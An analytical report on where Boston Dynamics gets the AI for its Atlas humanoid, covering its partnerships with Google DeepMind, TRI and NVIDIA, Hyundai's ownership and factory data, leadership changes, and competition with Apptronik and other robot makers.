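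The evidence that Boston Dynamics uses NVIDIA's robot models is weaker. Boston Dynamics called itself an early adopter of Isaac GR00T, a set of NVIDIA tools and models for humanoids. An NVIDIA announcement republished by the Edge AI and Vision Alliance listed it among the companies with early access to GR00T N1, one of those models. Early access lets engineers try a model without committing to it. In a 2026 announcement carried in GamesBeat's *Nvidia and robotics leaders take physical AI to the real world*, NVIDIA named Boston Dynamics as a user of its simulators and of Cosmos, its world models. It named six companies as adopting the GR00T N models, but not Boston Dynamics.

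Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics, has its own relationship with NVIDIA. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia and Hyundai deepen their robotics push around Atlas*, reported that the two companies expanded their alliance after talks in Seoul and that it centers on Atlas and a $5.9 billion "AI Valley" in South Korea. A decision by Hyundai could therefore make NVIDIA more important to Atlas.

NVIDIA and DeepMind are also developing a physics engine called Newton with Disney Research, and NVIDIA built the latest version of Isaac Lab on it. If Boston Dynamics upgrades to that version, its in-house training will use some of DeepMind's work too. That would create little dependence, because Newton and Isaac Lab are open source and Boston Dynamics could keep using them even if NVIDIA or DeepMind stopped working on them.

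### Orbit and the factory's computers

Boston Dynamics' customers manage their robots with a program called Orbit. Rodriguez told Koetsier in *Boston Dynamics* that a customer marks the places for Spot to inspect, and the fleet software decides which robot to send. According to TMTPost, workers at a Michelin tire plant in South Carolina set up about 350 inspection points and use Spot's companion software to track motor temperatures and set alarms. The plant credited these inspections with helping to generate 72 repair orders.

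For Atlas, Orbit will also connect to the systems that schedule a factory's production and track its stock. In the cart-and-shelf example, the factory's system would list the parts the line needs next, and Orbit could pass that order to a robot. Rodriguez told Koetsier that such integration is a big part of the cost of putting new technology into a factory. Boston Dynamics has experience with it from hundreds of customers, which neither TRI nor DeepMind can easily match.

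Boston Dynamics also promised that once one Atlas learns a task, the whole fleet can do it immediately. Copying a policy to identical robots is easy because the policy is a file. But the copied policy may need more training at a plant with different carts, lighting or parts.

Orbit could overlap with Google DeepMind's embodied reasoning (ER) model. Orbit distributes work across a fleet, and the ER model can coordinate several robots on a shared job. Orbit could sensibly assign jobs while the ER model plans the steps of each one, but neither company has described how the two would work together.

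### Hyundai's factory data

Hyundai can provide data from its factories, which an AI laboratory cannot easily buy. Crowe reported that this data will go to RMAC, the training center in Georgia. Wong Jae Lee, a Hyundai manufacturing executive, claimed at the announcement that no company has more real-world data. His claim is impossible to check, and the kind of data matters more than the amount.

Engineers can use ordinary factory records to find out what a part weighs, where it is stored and when the line needs it. Matt Malchano, Boston Dynamics' vice president of software, said in TechFinitive's *Boston Dynamics VP* that humanoids will be most effective with detailed models of a facility and a lot of data on how it operates. Hyundai should have plenty of both. But imitation learning needs recordings of a robot doing the task, and a car plant has none until a robot works there. Malchano also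 pointed out that robots have no equivalent of the internet to learn from and lack information about how hard to grip things.

In Hyundai Motor Group's *Zachary Jackowski, Chief Product and Technology Officer of Boston Dynamics*, Jackowski said Boston Dynamics had studied possible uses for Atlas across Hyundai's plants. He also told potential recruits that they would have access to data centers and test laboratories. These would help Boston Dynamics train larger models itself, although Jackowski did not say it was doing so.

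Malchano said that the Atlas robots going to Hyundai and DeepMind in 2026 were "for data collection and initial application testing". This is better evidence than TechSpot's unattributed claim that Atlas data would help improve Gemini, because it comes from an executive. But it doesn't establish who owns the recordings, or whether Boston Dynamics may use those made at DeepMind to train its own models.

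### What staff said about their own manipulation models

Malchano described Atlas as having two brains. In his account, DeepMind's model is the cognitive brain, which recognizes things and breaks a vague request like "clear the workspace" into steps. Boston Dynamics built the "physical brain", which moves the robot around and grasps objects.

But in January Rodriguez had said that Boston Dynamics needed a partner to establish new kinds of VLA, and a VLA does much of what Malchano assigned to the physical brain. Malchano may have simplified the design for a general audience, or he may have meant an arrangement like the LBM's, with Boston Dynamics' controller beneath a partner's model. He also confirmed that the partnership includes Spot, which the January release had left out.

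Rodriguez also divides the software into physical intelligence and reasoning intelligence. Physical intelligence includes balance, agility, and grabbing and moving things. Reasoning intelligence includes working out the steps of a task and judging whether an object looks heavy. When Koetsier asked about Boston Dynamics' foundation models, Rodriguez replied that the company was investing in both kinds and had invested heavily in reasoning over the last couple of years. He did not say how much of that work partners had done, and that period includes the collaborations with both TRI and DeepMind.

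Robotics Summit's speaker profile of *Alberto Rodriguez* for its May 2026 conference is the clearest sign of in-house work on VLAs. It lists controls, RL, VLAs and applications as the work of the teams he leads. He also said in a Boston Dynamics webinar that his group is responsible for developing and implementing the AI strategy for Atlas. This is good evidence that the company has people who understand VLAs. They could be training a new one, adapting DeepMind's to Atlas, or both.

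Jackowski told Hyundai Motor Group that his company's main advantage was understanding both its customers and every part of the robot, including the AI. He did not mention DeepMind or discuss manipulation models. No one at Boston Dynamics appears to have said publicly in 2026 that the company was training a general manipulation model as an alternative to Gemini.

### Who supplies each layer

In the table, "confirmed" means Boston Dynamics or the supplier has stated the claim, "reported" means it comes from journalists, and "unknown" means no public source appears to settle the question.

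| Layer | Prototype, 2024–2025 | Product version, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Task planning | Unknown; the LBM needed a new prompt for each stage | Confirmed as a plan: Google DeepMind |
| Manipulation | Confirmed: Boston Dynamics, and TRI for the LBM | Confirmed for the fridge lift: Boston Dynamics. Unknown for factory parts |
| Locomotion and balance | Confirmed: Boston Dynamics, with the RAI Institute for some RL | Confirmed: Boston Dynamics |
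| Perception | Confirmed: Boston Dynamics | Confirmed as a plan: Google DeepMind, for interpreting scenes. Unknown for the rest |
| Fleet management | Unknown | Confirmed: Boston Dynamics' Orbit |
| Training data | Confirmed: Boston Dynamics and TRI | Confirmed: teleoperation at RMAC. Reported: Hyundai's factory data |

The most important unknown is who will supply the policy that Atlas uses to handle factory parts. Hyundai wants Atlas to do this work from 2028. The policy could come from the LBM, Gemini or an in-house model.

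### How much Boston Dynamics depends on outside models

One reading of this evidence is that Boston Dynamics buys its general intelligence and develops the body and motor control itself. Malchano described almost exactly this arrangement. The movements the company has trained and published by itself also fit this reading, because they show strength and agility and involve no language or planning. The arrangement also makes economic sense, because a model like Gemini takes far more data and computing power than a robot maker normally has. Boston Dynamics can instead spend its money on problems Google has less experience with.

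A drawback of the arrangement is that Apptronik, a direct competitor, also uses Gemini, so DeepMind's model alone cannot make Atlas better than other humanoids. Boston Dynamics would have to stand out through its hardware, control software and knowledge of factories. Rodriguez called physical intelligence a competitive strength, but he also told Koetsier that balance and locomotion are "not that difficult anymore". If other companies have solved them too, the part of the system that Boston Dynamics kept is becoming less valuable.

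On the other reading, Boston Dynamics keeps several partners and its own models so that it doesn't depend on any of them. It worked with TRI, the RAI Institute and NVIDIA at the same time, and tested DeepMind's ER model before the partnership began. It also employs people who work on vision-language-action models. When it advertised a talk by Rodriguez, it said the talk would cover its own AI research and called general manipulation skills necessary for making humanoids practical. It would have little reason to do this research if it meant to leave manipulation entirely to Google.

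However, having many partners does not make a company independent if each supplies something different. The RAI Institute's policies can make Atlas turn a cartwheel, but neither they nor NVIDIA's simulators can find the right bracket in a bin. Of the known partners, only TRI and possibly NVIDIA, with its GR00T model, have offered models that could replace DeepMind's VLA. The TRI collaboration has probably shrunk or ended, and there is no public evidence that Atlas has run on GR00T.

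If Google withdrew Gemini or raised its price sharply, Atlas could still walk, balance and lift. An ordinary program could replace the planner for jobs with a fixed order of steps. Boston Dynamics could train a new policy for familiar parts from its own demonstrations, and it could build a VLA on a freely available vision-language model, as TRI has done. It would mainly lose time and the ability to handle unfamiliar objects and instructions. That loss would be small while Atlas only sorts a few kinds of part but would grow as Hyundai gave the robots more varied work.

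For now, the evidence fits the first reading better, with the in-house VLA work as a hedge of unknown size. Boston Dynamics has publicly committed robots and a product plan to DeepMind, while the only public signs of its own general models are job descriptions and broad statements about investment. This could change under Rohit Prasad, who became chief executive in October 2026 after building AI models at Amazon. Pearl (2026), in *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout, an Ex-Amazon AI Chief Will Now*, guessed that Boston Dynamics wanted him to do something similar there.

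## Staff moves and Hyundai's ownership

By the end of February 2026, both leaders of the Atlas project with Toyota Research Institute (TRI) had left their posts. Russ Tedrake now runs Walden Robotics, a TRI spinout, and Scott Kuindersma had resigned as head of robotics research at Boston Dynamics. Boston Dynamics' chief executive had also left, and its chief technology officer had gone to Google DeepMind. These moves may not explain the new partnership, since most of them have other plausible causes.

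| Date | Person | Left | Next post |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Aaron Saunders | Boston Dynamics, where he had been chief technology officer | Vice president of robotics hardware engineering, Google DeepMind |
| January 2026 | Russ Tedrake | TRI | Chief executive, Walden Robotics |
| 27 February 2026 | Robert Playter | Boston Dynamics, chief executive | Retirement |
| 27 February 2026 | Scott Kuindersma | Boston Dynamics, vice president of robotics research | Not confirmed |
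| 7 October 2026 | Rohit Prasad | Amazon, which announced his departure in December 2025 | Chief executive, Boston Dynamics |

### The departures

Saunders spent about two decades at Boston Dynamics and was an early developer of BigDog. He stepped down as chief technology officer before publicly naming a new employer. He had announced his departure on LinkedIn by early September 2025, and OODA Loop's *Agility Robotics, Boston Dynamics see leadership changes* covered the announcement. Semafor's *Google DeepMind hires Boston Dynamics CTO, deepens push into robotics* (2025) revealed on 21 November that DeepMind had hired him. Crowe dates both the departure and the hiring to November.

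Playter joined Boston Dynamics in 1994, two years after its founding. He stepped down on 10 February 2026 (Wessling, 2026, *Boston Dynamics CEO Robert Playter steps down*) and stayed until the 27th. Amanda McMaster, the chief financial officer, then ran the company in the interim. Hyundai Motor's shares rose by as much as 5.9 percent the next day, and American Bazaar attributed the rise to hopes that Hyundai would bring its robots to market faster.

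Former employees told Jones (2026), in *C-suite exodus at Boston Dynamics*, that the board had pushed out top executives because the company's lead over its competitors was shrinking, and that Boston Dynamics was under pressure to deliver working humanoids to Hyundai sooner. The chief operating officer and the chief strategy officer had also left by then. A spokesperson replied that the changes would help the company prepare for mass production, without confirming or denying that anyone had been forced out.

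The former employees may hold a grudge, so their account needs some caution. It fits Hyundai's published production targets and its shareholders' reaction. But they complained about the speed of delivery, and Jones did not report anyone connecting the departures with the choice of an AI partner.

Kuindersma's departure matters more to the TRI project. Star News Korea (2026) reported on 19 February that he had resigned and would leave on the 27th, the same day as Playter. Komo's *Who are Boston Dynamics's decision-makers?*, a page in an online business directory, instead lists his departure in January and an expected move to Google DeepMind in June. Neither Kuindersma nor DeepMind appears to have confirmed the move, and Jones's article on the departures does not name him, so it is safer to treat the move as a rumor.

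Wherever he went, the TRI collaboration had lost both people who set it up, one at each company. Other engineers at the two companies could have continued it, since more than 30 people had worked on the large behavior model (LBM). But a research partnership without a product deadline depends heavily on senior staff who want it to continue.

Boston Dynamics filled part of the gap with Zack Jackowski, who had presented Atlas in Las Vegas as the robot's general manager. By June he was chief product and technology officer, according to TMTPost.

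### A chief executive from the AI industry

Prasad spent 12 years at Amazon, where he helped turn the voice assistant Alexa from a research project into a mass-market service and later led the development of Nova, Amazon's family of foundation models. Before that, he worked for nearly 14 years at Raytheon BBN Technologies, where he led machine learning research, according to INDIA New England News' *Boston Dynamics Appoints Rohit Prasad as Chief Executive Officer* (2026). Pearl pointed out that his background is mainly in AI rather than robotics.

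Rohit Prasad, the new chief executive, cannot have had a part in choosing DeepMind, because he arrived nine months after the choice was announced. Goldman (2025) reported his exit from Amazon only three weeks before that announcement, in *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy announces departure of AI exec Rohit Prasad*.

Prasad's appointment is better evidence of what the board wants next. The board chose someone who has built foundation models and sold products that run on them, rather than a more obvious candidate such as a roboticist or a manufacturing executive. He knows what it would cost to train a large model in-house, which could lead him either to start such a project or to decide against one. He would also be harder for Google to mislead about what Gemini can do. Neither his statement nor Hyundai's mentioned DeepMind.

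### What Hyundai owns and what it wants

Hyundai agreed in December 2020 to pay $880 million for control of Boston Dynamics, according to Crowe. In July 2026 it announced that it was going ahead with buying SoftBank's remaining shares, according to *波士顿动力，等来救兵？* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu. The purchase leaves Hyundai with no outside shareholder to consult, but it changes little about who decides. Hyundai had held a large majority since 2021, and its vice chairman, Chang Jae-hoon, also chairs the Boston Dynamics board. The purchase cannot have caused the DeepMind partnership, because it came six months after the partnership was announced.

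Huxiu put Boston Dynamics' losses from 2021 to 2025 at about 8.5 billion yuan (roughly $1.2 billion), including 2.64 billion yuan (almost $400 million) in 2025. According to Crowe, Spot and Stretch brought in around $130 million that year. Star News Korea reported that Hyundai had set up a planning team under Chang and was preparing to list Boston Dynamics on the Nasdaq, although Huxiu considered a 2027 listing unlikely.

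Hyundai wants to use Atlas outside car plants as well as in them. At the Consumer Electronics Show in January 2026, it named construction, energy and facilities management as possible uses for the robot. That summer, its chairman, Chung Euisun, said the group was turning from a traditional carmaker into a supplier of "physical AI", the industry's term for AI that controls machines. The Korean newspaper Newsway quoted him in *구글도 못 푼 숙제···현대차 보스턴다이나믹스 미래* (2026).

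Hyundai also has a financial reason to seek outside customers. Pearl cites expert estimates that an Atlas costs $130,000 to $140,000 to build, and that the cost could fall to $30,000 once the company has made 50,000. Hyundai and Kia plan to take about 25,000, so other customers would have to buy the other half to reach that number. A robot that can learn unfamiliar work is easier to sell to a construction company than one that can only sort car parts.

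### Did Hyundai want to avoid a rival's laboratory?

Toyota competes with Hyundai almost everywhere, so Hyundai might naturally not want Toyota's researchers to help develop the robot that will work in its factories. No one at Hyundai, Boston Dynamics or TRI appears to have given this as a reason for the switch.

The circumstantial case is reasonable. Under the 2024 agreement, data from Atlas would help train TRI's models. That was harmless while a prototype practiced on Spot parts in a laboratory, but recordings from a Hyundai plant would show how the plant stores its parts, how fast the line runs and where the robots fail. Toyota was also becoming a competitor in robots. It backed Walden and was developing its own humanoid, so it had more use for what its researchers learned from Atlas.

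The main fact against this explanation is that Boston Dynamics had been under Hyundai's control for more than three years when it signed the TRI agreement. Hyundai then let the project run and let both companies publicize the results in August 2025. If Hyundai objected in principle to Toyota, it should have said so in 2024.

Despite this objection, Hyundai may have been willing to share research with Toyota but not a product, and Atlas became a product in January 2026. But Google is not obviously a safer partner for a carmaker with secrets to protect. DeepMind's software has since run in another company's humanoid on Mercedes-Benz production lines, and DeepMind wants what its models learn on one robot to help them control others. Hyundai could reply that Google sells no cars and has a commercial reason to keep its customers' secrets. Without seeing the contracts, outsiders can't tell whether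 Hyundai negotiated better protection from Google than it had from Toyota.

Rivalry with Toyota may therefore have made it easier for Hyundai to let the TRI project lapse. It is a less convincing reason for bringing in DeepMind, because Hyundai could have avoided Toyota by having Boston Dynamics build its own models or by choosing a supplier that did not also serve Hyundai's competitors.

### Did Boston Dynamics need a larger model?

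Of the three explanations, only this one has anything close to a direct statement behind it. In the January 2026 release, Alberto Rodriguez said that Boston Dynamics needed a partner to help it establish new kinds of vision-language-action models (VLAs). He did not compare DeepMind with TRI or complain about the LBM. Playter told Crowe the same day that the work left to automate is difficult "because the tasks vary so much", and that AI was the answer.

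In *Google DeepMind wants to build an AI brain*, Rogers quotes Kanishka Rao, an engineer at DeepMind, comparing a robot that does backflips with one that scrambles eggs. The first has to understand its own body, and the second has to understand the world. Rao was explaining why variety is a problem for a company like Boston Dynamics, though he did not name it. Boston Dynamics is among the best in the world at tasks like the backflip, and Gemini's training on web data is meant to help with tasks like scrambling eggs.

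Hyundai could not easily fill this gap itself. Huxiu lists what the group's companies contribute, including factories, actuators and logistics, but does not list a large general-purpose model. Huxiu also argues that the cost of setting up and adjusting Atlas at each factory is what limits its spread, and a general model is supposed to reduce that cost.

One good objection is that TRI was building VLAs on freely available models by February 2026, so Boston Dynamics could have stayed with TRI and still used a larger model. Another is that nobody has published a test in which Gemini outperforms an LBM on Atlas, so the company based its choice on private results or on an expectation that Gemini would do better.

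The first objection is weaker than it looks. A model that anyone can download is usually behind its developer's best one, and TRI would have had to wait for each new release. DeepMind can train the general model and the robot model together and change one to suit the other. For a company with a 2028 deadline, access to the people who build Gemini may have mattered more than the size of any particular model. DeepMind has not published the size of its Gemini Robotics models, so "larger" is an assumption. It is more accurate to say that Boston Dynamics needed broader knowledge and more researchers than TRI could offer, which seems to be the best-supported of the three explanations.

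### Did personal ties bring the companies together?

Saunders's new job at DeepMind became public just over six weeks before the partnership did. He knew Atlas better than almost anyone, and he had worked at Boston Dynamics for more than three years under Google's ownership. If Kuindersma also joined DeepMind, two of the most senior technical people behind Atlas would be working for the robot's new AI supplier.

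These connections probably made some difference, since a former colleague can explain what a robot can do and whom to call about it. But neither company has credited the partnership to Saunders, and the timing makes it less likely that he caused it. DeepMind named Boston Dynamics as an early tester of its embodied reasoning model in March 2025, when he was still technology chief there. Two companies of this size would also normally need more than six weeks to agree on a joint research program and a fleet of robots. The talks probably began before DeepMind announced his appointment, and they may have led to it.

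Saunders's job is also a poor match for the partnership. DeepMind hired him to run hardware engineering, while the partnership is about putting DeepMind's software into a robot that Boston Dynamics has already designed. Boston Dynamics had similar ties to TRI. Kuindersma and Tedrake had run a successful project together for more than a year, but that did not make TRI the partner for the product.

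Staff moves are weak evidence of motive in general, and a little arithmetic shows why. Let $T$ be the claim that personal ties brought about the partnership and $M$ the fact that a senior Boston Dynamics executive joined DeepMind shortly before it. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the claim once the move is known:

$$P(T \mid M) = \frac{P(M \mid T)\,P(T)}{P(M \mid T)\,P(T) + P(M \mid \text{not } T)\,(1 - P(T))}$$

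Suppose someone gave the claim a 20 percent chance of being true before hearing about Saunders's move. If such a move had a 30 percent chance of happening if the claim is true and a 15 percent chance if it is false, the news would raise their estimate to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.12), or 33 percent. These numbers are invented, but whatever the numbers, the move is strong evidence only if it would have been very unlikely were the claim false. It was not that unlikely, because DeepMind was expanding in robotics, few people have led the engineering of a humanoid, and Saunders had already given up his post.

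People leave DeepMind as well. 冯 (2026), in *「机器人黑手党」要来了，这群从 DeepMind 出走的人，正在搅动硅谷*, describes the researchers who have left its robotics team as a "mafia" that is shaking up Silicon Valley, comparing them to the groups of former colleagues who founded earlier generations of startups. So many people in the field change employers that almost any partnership will happen close to a move that seems to explain it. Observers then remember that move and forget the others. Tedrake left TRI in the month of the DeepMind announcement, which is just as suggestive as Saunders's move and would support a different explanation.

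### DeepMind's other robot makers

DeepMind also had reasons to want the partnership. Its robotics chief said in 2021 that robotics was ten years behind the rest of AI, which Semafor partly attributed to a lack of data. A model meant for every kind of robot also needs data from many different robot bodies, and few companies can provide a humanoid as capable as Atlas.

Rogers reported in September 2026 that the US Federal Communications Commission had barred new foreign-built humanoids and robot dogs from the country. The ban shuts out new models from Chinese companies like Unitree and could also affect humanoids that Agile Robots, DeepMind's German partner, builds abroad. It makes American humanoids more valuable to Google and gives Boston Dynamics and Apptronik a stronger position with DeepMind than they had in January, when DeepMind could still hope to put its software into Chinese robots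 sold in America.

Boston Dynamics and Apptronik, both American companies, now compete for customers with models from the same supplier, and Apptronik has more public results. DeepMind used Apptronik's Apollo 2 for the whole-body demonstration in July and the factory trial in November. Like Boston Dynamics, Apptronik appears to have early access, robots in DeepMind's laboratory and a carmaker's plant to practice in.

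A joint research program could still give Boston Dynamics influence that its competitors do not have over how DeepMind designs the next VLA. Its engineers might, for example, help decide whether the model sends targets to Boston Dynamics' balance software or commands the joints directly. DeepMind would also learn to control Atlas's particular hands and joints, although Apptronik can expect the same for Apollo. Neither DeepMind nor Boston Dynamics has announced that Boston Dynamics will get early or exclusive access to any models.

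Boston Dynamics has clearer advantages that don't depend on Google. It deployed more than 500 robots in 2025, and Playter told Crowe that it had a team for integration, service and repair, while most competitors were giving demonstrations or leaving customers to find their own applications. Hyundai, its parent company, has also promised to buy more robots than any other humanoid maker can count on selling to its own parent.

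On this view, the partnership does more to keep Boston Dynamics from falling behind than to put it ahead. Figure, an American startup, has had a humanoid move more than 90,000 parts in a BMW plant, and Agility Robotics' humanoid has carried more than 100,000 containers in warehouses, according to Huxiu. Apptronik would have had access to Gemini either way, so Boston Dynamics would have taken a considerable risk by staying out.

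In return, Boston Dynamics provided robots. Former employees told Jones that the company was still making only a few Atlas robots a month, so each one sent to DeepMind delays deliveries to Hyundai's training center. Boston Dynamics presumably expects more than a license that its competitors could also get, but it may simply have had to offer the robots to get DeepMind's attention.

Saunders' appointment adds a longer-term risk for Boston Dynamics. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind taps Boston Dynamics' former CTO* linked it to the plan to make Gemini a universal system for robots. A hardware engineer is useful for that because someone has to understand all the different machines. But Saunders could also lead the design of Google's own robot. Google already does something similar with phones, licensing Android to other manufacturers while selling its own devices. DeepMind has not announced a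 humanoid, but if Saunders designed one there, Boston Dynamics would be buying its robot's AI from a competitor that had its former CTO building rival hardware.
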